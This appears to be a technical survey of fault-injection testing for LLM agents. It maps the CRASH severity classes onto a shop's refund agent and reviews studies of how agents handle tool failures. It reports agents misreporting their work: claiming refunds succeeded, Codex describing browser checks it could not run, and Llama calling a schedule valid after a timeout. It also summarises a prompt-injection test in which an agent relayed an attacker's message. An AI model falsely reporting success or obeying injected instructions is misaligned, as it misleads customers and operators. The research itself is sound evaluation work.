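Since a client often can't tell a Catastrophic failure from a Restart failure, Laranjeiro used a simpler scale with three outcomes for client-side tests. "Correct" means an expected error, "crash" an unexpected exception, and "error" a normal-looking reply that contains a message about an internal problem. The scale has no category for Silent failures because recognising one requires knowing which answers are valid, and Laranjeiro didn't know this for the public services he tested.

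Agent testers who run the test shop can inspect its payment records and use all five severity classes. Testers who can only chat with a company's live agent will see crashes and error messages, but they won't be able to tell a false refund confirmation from a true one.

According to Laranjeiro, a failure that persists once valid requests resume may indicate a more severe problem. A tester can check for this by removing the fault and letting the agent serve another customer. If the agent has stored a note that refunds are unavailable, it may keep refusing them after the payment provider has recovered.

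### The classes applied to `refund_order`

There seems to be no published version of the CRASH scale for agents. The version in this table is based on the definitions for operating systems and services, and nobody has tested it on a large set of runs. In each case, a customer has asked for a refund of 15 euros and the tester has injected a fault.

| Class | What the agent does | How the tester detects it |
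|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | causes damage beyond the task, such as refunds to other customers | compare all the shop's records before and after the run |
| Restart | repeats the call, or waits, until the time limit | the harness stops the run |
| Abort | ends the run with an unhandled error | the harness or the operating system reports it |
| Silent | reports success although the refund failed | compare the agent's messages with the payment records |
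| Hindering | reports a failure but gives the wrong cause, such as "that order does not exist" during an outage | compare the agent's messages with the injector's log |

Laranjeiro's wider definition of Silent is more useful here because it covers abnormal completions without an error, such as when an agent pays the 15 euros twice and reports one refund.

Hindering failures are easier to identify than they were in 1997, because the tester chose the fault and so knows the true cause. They can also harm users. A customer who is told that the order doesn't exist may spend an hour looking for another order number, when waiting ten minutes would have solved the problem.

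An agent may tell a customer that a refund went through because the tool falsely returned "refunded" and nothing available to the agent contradicted it. Koopman and colleagues classified failures by their effect on the user, which would make this a Silent failure, but they also excluded errors that the operating system had no reasonable way to detect. For agents, it seems best to count the failure, since the customer is misled whether or not the agent could have detected the error, and to record separately whether the agent had evidence that the message was false.

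A run can also belong to more than one class. For example, the agent might tell the customer that the money is on its way before an unhandled error ends the run. A tester who records only the Abort leaves out the false promise. Recording every class that applies is safer, even if the counts add up to more than the number of failed runs.

### What users report

The closest published counterpart is a classification of bug reports in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 255 bugs that appear only when the harness mishandles a particular model output. The reports came from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. The study doesn't use the CRASH classes, and the last column of this table gives an approximate match to them.

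| Symptom | Reports | Share | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | 42% | Silent |
| Crash | 71 | 28% | Abort |
| Error message in place of a normal answer | 34 | 13% | Hindering, in part |
| Retry loop | 33 | 13% | Restart |
| Hang | 9 | 4% | Restart |

The third symptom fits least well. In one CrewAI case, the model tried to ask a coworker a question but left out the coworker's name, and the user received a Python error about a "NoneType" object. That message is accurate but almost useless for finding the cause, whereas a Hindering failure reports the wrong cause.

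The shares don't show how often each failure happens. Chen and colleagues selected reports that had attracted some discussion, and people can only report what they notice, so silent errors probably make up more than 42% of failures. In one silent error, Codex described checking a web page with the browser's developer tools, which it couldn't access. The user could discover this only by comparing the description with the log of tool calls.

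Retry loops and hangs both end at the time limit, but they need different repairs and have different effects. A looping agent keeps making model calls, which cost money, and its failed attempts fill up its context, which can make its later work worse. A tester should therefore record which of the two caused a Restart failure.

The study also shows that a failure's class depends heavily on the harness. An unexpected value in a tool argument triggered the failure in 62 reports. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash, because its wrappers often pass the program's exception on. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so the model can retry, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 appeared as raw error messages. A developer can therefore move failures from one class to another without making the model better at its task. Catching every exception will remove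 the Aborts, but they become Silent failures if the agent then replies as though nothing had happened.

### Stopping can be the correct response

When the payment provider is down for the whole run, no agent can send the refund. An agent that says so and explains what the customer can do next passes the robustness test, and its response falls into none of the five failure classes. A task-success score would count the same run as a failure because the refund was not sent. Operating systems are tested for robustness in the same way, and pass when they answer a bad call with the right error code.

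This happened in the experiment with MCP-Injector. In one run, the agent told the user that it couldn't query the map-search tool and offered to try another approach. The model judge gave it 0 out of 10 on every measure. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring conflates "adaptive and maladaptive behaviors under the same low score".

They sorted the 450 runs with faults into six categories. The examples below all come from the larger of their two models in the LangChain framework, and the last column applies the CRASH classes to them.

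| Category | Example | CRASH class |
|---|---|---|
| Non-completion (7% of runs) | kept retrying after "access denied" until it reached a limit | Restart |
| Catastrophic completion | apologised that it lacked the ability to run the tools | pass or Hindering |
| Graceful degradation | said the map search was unavailable and offered an alternative | pass |
| Tool bypass (6%) | compared two programming interfaces from memory | Silent, unless it said so |
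| Partial degradation (56%) | filled gaps in data about fruit with its own knowledge | Silent, unless it said so |
| Unaffected | answered a question about conferences from memory after its tools failed | Silent, unless it said so |

Here, "catastrophic" instead describes a completed run with a worthless answer, and the example did no damage outside the task. That agent and the one with the map search both told the user that a tool wouldn't work, and both scored 0, yet they are in different categories. The difference may be the stated cause. "I don't have the ability" suggests a permanent limitation of the agent, but an injected error had blocked the tool.

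In the last row, the answer about conferences was good and scored 9.4 for completing the task. It was also honest if the agent told the user that the information came from memory and might be out of date. The six categories don't show whether it did, so converting their shares into CRASH counts requires reading the agents' messages.

Non-completion combines two CRASH classes: Restart, for runs that reached a time or step limit, and Abort, for runs that ended in an unhandled exception. For the larger model, 18 of the 20 non-completions were timeouts. The time limit was 50 minutes, far longer than a customer would wait in a chat. With a one-minute limit, a Restart failure would be only slightly worse than an Abort.

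If an honest explanation counts as a pass, an agent that answers every request with "refunds are currently unavailable" would pass every test in which that is true. The tester should therefore publish the agent's success rate without faults next to the CRASH counts. Runs with a transient fault also need a stricter oracle if the shop expects the agent to retry before giving up.

### Whether the damage can be undone

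Two failures in the same class can leave the shop in very different positions. If an agent reports a refund that never went out, the failure is Silent, and the shop can still pay the customer once somebody discovers the mistake. If the agent pays a refund twice and reports one payment, the failure is also Silent, but the shop has to ask for the money back and may not get it. An Abort can likewise happen before any payment or after a wrong one.

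The CRASH class therefore needs a second dimension. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agent failures by the scope of the possible harm, whether it is reversible, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the failure before the harm occurred. These ratings are the authors' judgements and are meant as illustrations. The CRASH classes cover detection fairly well and scope only at the top of the scale, but they do not cover reversibility.

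A more precise scheme comes from security testing. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades a run by the worst action that the agent carried out for an attacker:

- L0: no harmful effect.
- L1: the agent tried a harmful action, but a control blocked it.
- L2: a reversible action that affects only the user.
- L3: an irreversible action that affects only the user.
- L4: an effect on another person, an outside address or shared data.
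- L5: an action that expands someone's access rights.
- L6: a chain of harmful actions that grow more severe.

A program assigns the severity level from the log of tool calls and a small table of whether each tool's effects can be undone and whom they can reach. In one test, the user's data contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and a defence removed tools such as the one for sending email. The benchmark's own check detected no successful attacks in 55 runs, but the severity scale showed one, in which the agent had passed on the attacker's message by inviting the attacker to a calendar event.

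Three language models graded the severity of 188 of the runs from a plain description of the agent's actions, and they matched the program's level in 86–97% of cases. All three missed every L6 chain because they graded the worst single step.

The table of effects has to fit the environment. Owiredu-Ashley scored adding text to a file as irreversible because the simulated drive kept no old versions. On a drive with a version history, the same action would be reversible. The entry for `refund_order` depends on the shop's payment system. If the shop sends refunds to the bank in a batch each evening, it can cancel a wrong one until then.

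This scale can't replace the CRASH classes, because it grades only the agent's actions, not its statements. An agent that calls no tool and tells the customer "your refund is on its way" would score L0. The level rules also depend on an attacker's known goal, so for accidental faults the tester has to compare each action with the customer's request instead. A record for each failed run could contain the CRASH class, whether the shop can undo the effect, and whether the effect reached anyone besides the customer.

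### Two agents with 100 faulted runs each

Suppose a shop tests two agents with the same 100 faults, and each failed run belongs to only one class. The numbers are invented.

| | Catastrophic | Restart | Abort | Silent | Hindering | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 1 | 6 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 50 |
| Agent Y | 0 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 46 |

X has the higher pass rate, but with 100 runs each, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The vectors differ much more clearly.

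If the agent only prepares refunds and an employee checks each one against the order and the payment records, X is probably the better choice. The employee will catch most false reports before they reach a customer, but every hang or abort interrupts the work, and X has 18 of them compared with 45 for Y.

If the agent works alone at night, Y looks better. An aborted run can trigger an alarm or pass the case to the morning shift, but nobody will notice a false success, and X has 23 Silent failures to Y's 5. A designer of fault-tolerant systems might also count the Restart failures, which narrows the gap to 29 against 20. A shorter time limit would make Y's hangs less harmful.

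A weighted sum would hide this choice inside the weights. Suppose a Restart or Abort costs 1 and a Silent or Hindering failure, which misleads the customer, costs *s*. Leaving out the Catastrophic failure, the two agents cost the same when:

$$18 + 31s = 45 + 9s, \qquad s = \frac{27}{22} \approx 1.23$$

X is cheaper if misleading a customer costs less than about 1.2 times as much as an interruption, and Y is cheaper if it costs more. Few shops could estimate that ratio accurately enough to trust a single score.

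X's Catastrophic failure needs its own investigation. Comparing the agents on the most severe class of failure that occurs, as Koopman and colleagues suggested, would rank Y first, but one failure against none is weak evidence of a difference. Even with no Catastrophic failures in 100 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on Y's rate is about 3%. The log of X's failed run can show how the agent came to refund other customers' orders, and the shop may be able to block that path in the server.

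Whether the failures can be reversed could change the decision again. Suppose all 23 of X's Silent failures are refunds that never went out, while all five of Y's are double payments. A nightly comparison of confirmed refunds with bank payments would find both kinds of failure. The shop could send X's missing refunds the next morning, but the money from Y's double payments would already be gone.

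## How agents behave when their tools fail

Agents rarely crash when a tool fails. In the experiment with MCP-Injector, they usually finished the task but gave a much worse answer. Iannillo and colleagues gave 25 tasks to two open models, the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss, in three agent frameworks. They ran each combination with three seeds under three conditions (no injector, a null injection, and faults), for a total of 1,350 runs.

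A model judge scored how well each run completed its task. The average score fell by 60%, from 8.08 out of 10 with the null injection to 3.23 with faults. Depending on the model and framework, 88–97% of the faulted runs still finished, compared with 95–100% of the null runs. Even among tasks that the agent finished in both conditions, the score fell by 57%.

The 60% loss doesn't measure how badly the agents behaved, because about two thirds of the faults were permanent error messages that disabled every tool, and the judge gave 0 to an agent that honestly reported this. The loss also depended on whether the model could answer from memory. It was 19% for a unit-conversion task and 97% for a task about game trends that needed live data. Iannillo and colleagues don't report separate scores for each kind of fault, so the evidence on which faults agents handle well comes from other experiments.

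### Explicit errors

Agents handle error messages fairly well if all they have to do is report them honestly. Mazumder and Lia ran ten tests of each fault type on five agent configurations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in two different harnesses. This table shows how many of the ten each configuration passed, leaving out the four types of attack:

| Fault | Gemini 2.5 Flash (two harnesses) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 mini | Mean |
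|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 10, 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Server error | 10, 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | 10, 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Schema drift | 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Stale data | 5, 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Contradiction | 5, 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Answer to another question | 4, 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Empty result | 5, 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |

The top four rows cover what Mazumder and Lia call tool-execution faults, and Llama accounts for nearly all the failures in those rows. In one of its runs, a tool that checks a schedule's format timed out, and Llama told the user that the schedule was valid. DeepSeek did much better when a tool rejected its attempt to write a file. It looked through the directory and the instructions, then reported that it lacked the necessary permission.

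Finishing the task despite an error is harder. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. They listed every valid series of calls for each task in advance and injected a fault at a chosen step. Each fault was explicit or silent and affected either one call or every call to that tool. The numbers are the percentages of tasks that the agents handled correctly. A number after an arrow comes from runs whose prompt warned about tool failures and explained how to respond.

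| Model | No fault | Explicit, one call | Explicit, permanent | Silent, one call | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71 | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 68 → 71 | 35 → 47 | 12 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 42 | 42 → 49 | 19 → 24 | 3 → 10 | 2 → 6 |

An error that a single retry would fix lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores by almost nothing. It lowered Claude's score by 28 points, but with the warning Claude did about as well as it had without faults. Permanent errors remained a problem for every model.

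Part of that problem comes from the instructions. In a quarter of the tasks, no other tool could replace the broken one, so the correct response was to stop and say why. The standard prompt told the agent that it must complete all sub-tasks and didn't mention stopping. When the error was permanent, Gemini handled 9% of these cases correctly under that prompt and 60% with the warning, which explicitly allowed the agent to stop. Many benchmarks can't record stopping as a success. *Bench2Robust* (2026) includes impossible tasks only in training, because the existing evaluators it relies on give no completion credit for them.

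Gupta found much smaller effects with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In 80 runs per fault type, agents completed 98.75% of the tasks when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when they were rate limits. Gupta concludes that agents struggle to wait and retry when they hit a rate limit. This may be true, but the difference is only four runs and could easily be due to chance.

### Timeouts and delays

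The timeout results mostly show how agents react to an error message, not how they or their harnesses handle a long wait. Mazumder and Lia's published example, like Gupta's injector, simply gives the agent a timeout error (status code 408).

MCP-Injector makes the agent wait through delays and dropped responses, which made up 9.7% of its fault mix by weight. Their effect is unknown because they have no separate scores. The runs that reached the time limit can't be used to measure it either, because an agent that keeps retrying after "access denied" can also run out of time.

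Fairly basic measurements are missing for refund agents. A tester could delay the payment tool by 5, 30 and 90 seconds and record whether the customer gets any message during the delay, whether the harness retries the refund, and what the agent does if the first response arrives after it has given up.

### Silent faults

Agents passed only about half of Mazumder and Lia's tests with defective data (the bottom four rows of their table). DeepSeek, the best configuration, passed 29 of 40, and Llama passed 13. In one test, a user asked for India's current population, and the injector replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Llama and both versions of Gemini presented the old number as current, although the tool's response included the year. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave the newer figure.

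Mazumder and Lia wrote these data-quality tests themselves and ask readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. But the much larger experiment by Zhu and colleagues points the same way. Averaged over the nine models, and with the warning in the prompt, agents recovered from these shares of the faults they met:

- 81% of explicit errors that affected one call, but 28% of silent faults that did.
- 38% of permanent explicit errors, but 18% of permanent silent faults.

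These results are worse than they look, because the silent faults were meant to be easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write false responses that an agent could detect with common sense or basic logic, such as a negative price, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, or a completed payment with no transaction number. A subtler error, such as a slightly wrong refund amount, would be much harder to catch.

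With silent faults, Mazumder and Lia's agents passed about half of the tests, while the four models in Zhu and colleagues' table, when not given the warning, handled no more than 12% of their tasks correctly. Much of this gap comes from the different pass criteria. Mazumder and Lia's agents could pass by saying that the data looked old. Zhu and colleagues' models had to notice the problem, get a correct value by retrying or switching tools (or stop if neither was possible), and complete the remaining steps of a task that typically took five to eleven calls.

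In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite, that faults in a tool's output caused the least trouble. They tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks, each with one kind of problem and at least one way to reach the correct answer despite it. The examples in this table are adapted to the refund agent, and the accuracies are means over the twelve models.

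| Problem | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | the price arrives as "EUR 40.00" inside an unfamiliar field | 58% |
| Specification drift | the tool expects `amount_minor`, but its description says `amount` | 42% |
| Execution failure | the tool times out or raises an exception | 33% |
| Conflict between sources | two lookups give different prices | 32% |
| Invocation error | a wrapper drops the currency before the call reaches the tool | 26% |

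The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Tian and colleagues' output drift changes a value's format but not its content, so a model only has to read an unusual format, which language models do well. Mazumder and Lia's stale and irrelevant data had a normal format but the wrong content. For execution failures, the results again differ because of the pass criterion. Mazumder and Lia count an honest error report as a pass, while Tian and colleagues count it as a failure. The different kinds of problem also occurred in different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gaps in the table.

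### Conflicting sources

Studies disagree on what an agent should do when two tools contradict each other. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, an agent passes if it tells the user about the conflict instead of simply picking one of the values. The agents passed 26 of 50 tests. Llama, the weakest configuration overall, passed seven of its ten and tied with DeepSeek for the best result.

Tian and colleagues require the agent to give a single correct answer, which it can work out by checking that each source is complete, converting the values to the same format and resolving the contradiction. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, did this in 46% of the tasks. An agent that only reported the disagreement would fail this test but pass the other one.

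A shop needs an agent to resolve conflicts between records when it can and report them when it can't. Suppose the agent is processing a refund for a lamp, and the order record says the customer paid 40 euros while the payment record says 25. If a 15-euro discount explains the difference, the agent should find it and refund 25. If nothing explains it, the agent should tell a colleague about both numbers. A test for conflicting sources should therefore state in advance whether the agent can resolve the conflict with the available tools.

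### Model size and newer models

Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that the larger gpt-oss model tolerated faults better. They divided each run's score with faults by its score with the null injection and compared the two models on this ratio. The estimated difference was -0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.39 to 0.37, so either model could still have a sizeable advantage.

The larger model finished 91.1% of its faulted runs and the smaller one 95.6%. About half of this gap also existed without faults, and chance could explain the rest. On finished runs, the larger model's answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26). Without faults, the tasks were easy for both models, with average scores of 8.37 and 8.13 on finished runs, so a more capable model had little room to do better.

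Zhu and colleagues compared six open models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in size, the success rate without faults rose by 17.9 percentage points, but the rate of recovery from faults rose by only 4.9. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that improves more slowly with scale. It is plausible that recovery improves more slowly, but the six models came from four developers and differed in more than size. Two of the models, both from the Qwen3.5 series, have 35 and 397 billion parameters but had almost the same success rate without faults (41.5 and 42.0%) and with faults (16.9 and 16.6% on average).

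In Tian and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.0%, barely more than the 40.3% scored by a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Letting a model reason before it acts helped a little. The reasoning version of Qwen3.5 35B scored 41.9%, and the ordinary version scored 37.2%.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the newest models in these experiments except for the slightly newer ones used in SSCBench. None of the results covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those models may well do better, particularly at noticing absurd values, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

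### Frameworks and what agents do next

The framework around the model may matter more than the model's size, although the evidence is weak. In the MCP-Injector experiment, LangChain finished 95–97% of its faulted runs, the planning framework from MCP-Bench 91–95% and OpenAI's Agents SDK 88–95%. The planning framework lost 0.93 more points to faults than LangChain did (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.86), and OpenAI's SDK lost 0.84 more (-0.08 to 1.77). Iannillo and colleagues did not correct for testing several differences and call the effect suggestive.

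The planning framework also received far more faults per run, so its larger loss may not come from worse error handling. Fault count can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's framework received the fewest faults of the three and lost nearly as much.

The frameworks clearly differed in how agents reacted. For 1,302 faulted calls, Iannillo and colleagues looked at what the agent did immediately afterwards:

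| Framework | Called a different tool | Called the same tool again | Made no more calls and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning framework | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

This follows from how the frameworks decide when to stop. The planning framework prompts the model in every round for a new list of calls and a yes-or-no decision on whether to continue. The other two stop as soon as the model writes a reply without a tool call, so a model that has no other calls to try ends the run by answering.

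The planning framework also records the model's reasons for each round. In the records that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the larger model never identified whether an error was permanent or temporary. It typically attributed the error to wrongly formatted parameters and tried a small variation or a similar tool. Across all the frameworks, agents called the same failing tool at least three times in a row in 38 runs, including one run with twelve consecutive calls.

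Tian and colleagues report far more retrying. After the first failed call, their agents called the same tool again in 44–76% of runs, depending on the model. One likely reason for the difference is that Iannillo and colleagues counted every faulted call, including those that returned a false value the agent may not have noticed. An agent that believes a false value has no reason to repeat the call and moves on to the next tool.

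Frequent retries were not associated with better results. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, the most accurate model in Tian and colleagues' tests, and GPT-4o, one of the weaker ones, both retried often. In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools after the error without making progress. In another 26.7%, it stopped early or gave an invalid answer.

Changing the harness does not always make much difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 of Mazumder and Lia's 120 tests in each of its two harnesses, and its results for each fault differed by at most one test. In Gupta's comparison, agents using ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors. Agents using Reflexion, a more elaborate design in which the agent also reflects on its failures, did slightly worse, recovering from 35 of 52, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

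### Why the measured losses differ

In Gupta's experiment, faults lowered the pass rate by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. (The 8.8-point fall in the paper's abstract comes from rewording the tasks, not from faults.) Tian and colleagues ran 200 of their tasks with and without the injected problems, which lowered accuracy by roughly 35 to 50 points. The agents that Iannillo and colleagues tested lost 60% of their score.

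The studies tested different models and injected faults that differed in frequency and severity. Gupta's injector gave each call a 17.5% chance of a fault, and half of the faults were timeouts and soft rate limits, which a retry can fix. Tian and colleagues put a problem into every task but always left a way around it. MCP-Injector's faults were nearly all permanent and hit every tool. A developer therefore can't compare two agents using scores from different benchmarks, or use these figures to predict how much an agent's performance will drop in a particular deployment.

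### Retrying and switching tools

Retrying is cheap and works well on temporary errors. Mazumder and Lia added several remedies to Llama, their weakest agent, and repeated the tests. The numbers are passes out of ten:

| Fault | No remedy | Automatic retry | Schema-aware handling | All remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
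| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Contradiction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer to another question | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The harness repeats the failed call before the model sees the error, so the model has no decision to make. All three kinds of error then disappeared, including the refused permission. The refusal disappeared only because the injector changes just one response; a real refusal would usually recur on the second attempt. For tools such as `refund_order`, an automatic retry also risks paying the refund twice.

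Small differences in this table mean little, because the same agent without remedies passed eight of the server-error tests in the main experiment and only five here. Retrying clearly did not help with stale, contradictory or irrelevant data, since the harness gets no signal that a retry is needed.

Switching tools helps if a working substitute exists. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with a permanent explicit error, DeepSeek completed 68% of tasks where it could replace the broken tool directly, close to its 74% success rate without faults. Its success rate fell to 38% when it had to choose between longer alternative chains of tools, and to 28% when a task had several such branches. In the MCP-Injector experiment, switching could rarely help because a permanent fault also affected whatever tool the agent tried next.

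### Warnings and hints

The warning in Zhu and colleagues' prompt told agents to check whether results were complete and sensible, and it improved the overall result of all nine models. Gemini gained the most on silent faults that affected one call, where its success rate rose from 7% to 43%. The warning is easy to add. But Zhu and colleagues describe using it only in runs with faults, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a warned agent rejects a correct response. A shop would want to know this before deploying an agent, because an agent that rejects correct responses could refuse valid refunds.

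Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 tasks. After each failure, they gave the agent either a short explanation of the problem or ten more rounds without one. The explanation raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while the extra rounds raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84% with the explanation and 52% with the extra rounds.

The researchers conclude that agents fail mainly because they don't diagnose the problem, and that they can often recover once they know what it is. The comparison between the two kinds of help supports this well. But the explanation isn't available as a remedy in practice, because the researchers could give it only because they knew that the agent had failed and which fault they had injected.

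### Checking results

Silent faults need a check on the content of a response. Schema-aware handling raised Llama's passes on empty results from one to four, and all the remedies together raised them to seven. In *ToolMisuseBench*, a set of 6,800 tasks with repeatable faults, Sigdel and Baral (2026) likewise found that methods with access to the schema recovered better from particular faults, though overall success remained limited. A schema check cannot catch a stale population figure, because the figure still has the correct type.

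Reading a record again after changing it is a more direct check, and agents in SSCBench accepted fewer false success messages when a cue prompted them to do this. For other silent faults, Mazumder and Lia suggest similar checks, such as comparing timestamps with a limit on how old a source can be, comparing results across calls, and testing whether a response answers the question.

Babu and Agrawal combined several remedies in a "self-healing orchestrator", a program that controls the agent's steps. It classifies each sign of failure and picks a matching response, such as retrying after a timeout or refetching data that has gone stale. A verifier then checks the result. A deterministic program replaced the language model in the main experiments, so the results measure how well the recovery rules work, not how a model behaves.

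The orchestrator completed 98.8% of the tasks when faults were detectable, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone, 93.8% for replanning the whole task, and 70.1% for a fixed workflow without recovery. Choosing the right response mattered most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the orchestrator completed 94.0% of the tasks and retrying completed 85.3%, but with five attempts both completed more than 99%. Removing the classifier lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7% in runs with a nonzero fault rate, while removing the verifier had no effect.

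With silent faults, the complete orchestrator returned no wrong answers, but without the verifier 17.6% of its completed outputs were wrong. The simpler methods, none of which had a verifier, returned wrong answers in 13.2–15.5% of cases. The classifier can't choose a response until it receives a sign of failure, and a verifier's rejection provides one.

These experiments also seem to contradict the finding that agents have more trouble with bad data than with errors. When a fault occurred, the orchestrator completed every task with stale or contradictory data but only 79.3% of those with timeouts and 75.3% of those with unavailable tools. This is because the stale and contradictory data in this part of the benchmark came with a detectable signal. Once data is flagged as stale, fetching it again is easy, but an unavailable tool may not recover.

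Babu and Agrawal designed both the faults and the recovery rules, and they warn that the perfect result applies only to the silent faults they tested. A small check with a live model was inconclusive. Retrying, replanning and the full orchestrator each completed all 30 of their runs. In a separate comparison, the orchestrator completed all 30 runs with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it.

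## Agent failures these tests catch and miss

Fault injection triggers only the failures that a faulty interface can cause. The share of agent failures that these make up depends on where researchers look.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, went through 170 failed runs by hand. The runs came from τ-bench's simulated shop, a system that diagnoses cloud outages, a general agent for web and file tasks, and two earlier collections of failures. In each run, the researchers looked for the critical failure, the earliest mistake from which the agent did not recover, and gave it one of nine labels. Their percentages for the four groups convert into these totals:

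| Critical failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a tool's output | 52 | 31% |
| It departed from its instructions or plan | 41 | 24% |
| It lacked information about what the user wanted | 21 | 12% |
| It invented or dropped information | 17 | 10% |
| It misunderstood the goal and planned wrongly | 13 | 8% |
| A safety policy or access restriction blocked it | 10 | 6% |
| It couldn't reach a tool | 8 | 5% |
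| It had no tool for the request | 6 | 4% |
| It sent an invalid tool call | 1 | 1% |

The published percentages account for 169 of the runs. Only nine runs, about 5%, failed because of an unreachable tool or an invalid call. Including access restrictions brings the total to 19, or 11%.

The mix of failures in bug reports differs from the mix in research papers. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified 1,196 failures from GitHub and 397 from research papers. Failures of an external API or tool made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but 2.8% of those from papers. Planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers.

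Neither source shows how often each failure happens in use. Benchmark tools seldom break, and a connection problem was the critical failure in just one of the 39 failed runs from τ-bench. Developers report what visibly breaks, and the GitHub search used terms such as "timeout", "crash" and "loop", which favour the failures a robustness test would find. Li, Bahsoon and Chen also warn that the difference between the two sources may reflect which failures are visible in each.

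### Crashes, hangs and endless retries

The classic tests catch failures that stop a run or keep it from ending, such as an unhandled exception in the refund server or a harness that waits forever for a response.

A step limit also catches loops, whatever their cause. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on matching invoices with database records. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters often looped, and sometimes ran until the harness stopped it at 25 steps. These runs had no injected faults, so a tester who sees a loop in a faulted run should check whether the agent also loops without the fault.

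When a failure does start with a fault, injection makes it much easier to diagnose because the log already records the fault. Suppose an agent keeps calling a payment tool that returns errors. If the agent ignores an error message that explains the problem, it needs a retry limit or better recovery logic. If its request is valid but the provider has changed the interface, the developer needs to monitor the provider's versions. Li, Bahsoon and Chen label these two cases differently, although they look the same to the user. Telling them apart in ordinary logs is slow. The annotators for Barke and colleagues needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours in total.

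*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an earlier list of seven common errors in models' tool calls, including wrong argument values, names and types. Sending malformed arguments like these to a server tests only how the tool handles them. Measuring how often a model produces them requires running the model.

### Failures that need a new fault or a new oracle

An agent may repeat a payment after the response to the first one is lost, or accept a false report of success. Tests catch these failures only if they use the special injections described earlier and an oracle that checks the shop's records.

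Agents can also invent a result after an accurate error message. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks in which a required tool has already failed. Each task specifies the error the model saw and the evidence it would need to report success, so a tester can check every claim in the reply. The tasks cover five families of failure, each with a neutral user and with four kinds of user pressure.

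It is sensible to include customer pressure in a refund test. An agent that honestly tells a patient customer about an outage may still falsely confirm the refund to one who writes "just confirm it's on its way, my flight is boarding".

Zhu, Xie and colleagues also tried a policy that ties the agent's claims to evidence. The policy was associated with substantially fewer false reports, and the replies mostly remained useful. But the required tool had failed in these tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the policy would make an agent too cautious when a refund has gone through.

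### Mistakes with working tools

Many agent failures occur even when the tools work correctly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool always worked. It returned a value different from the one the model was likely to remember, so the answer showed which value the model had used.

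The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3% of these tasks, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 47.3%. The most common failure for nearly every model was skipping the tool, which happened in 12–29% of tasks. Seventeen of the models ignored the returned value in fewer than 6% of tasks, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11% and the 8B version in 30%. These two models also called tools in 78% and 98%, respectively, of the control tasks, which needed none.

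An agent can pass some fault-injection tests by ignoring its tools. In the test with India's outdated population figure, an agent that answered from memory could have passed. ToolFailBench counts the same behaviour as a failure. A tester who selects agents only by their resistance to false data may therefore choose one that trusts its memory too much, so the test suite should also include surprising but correct values.

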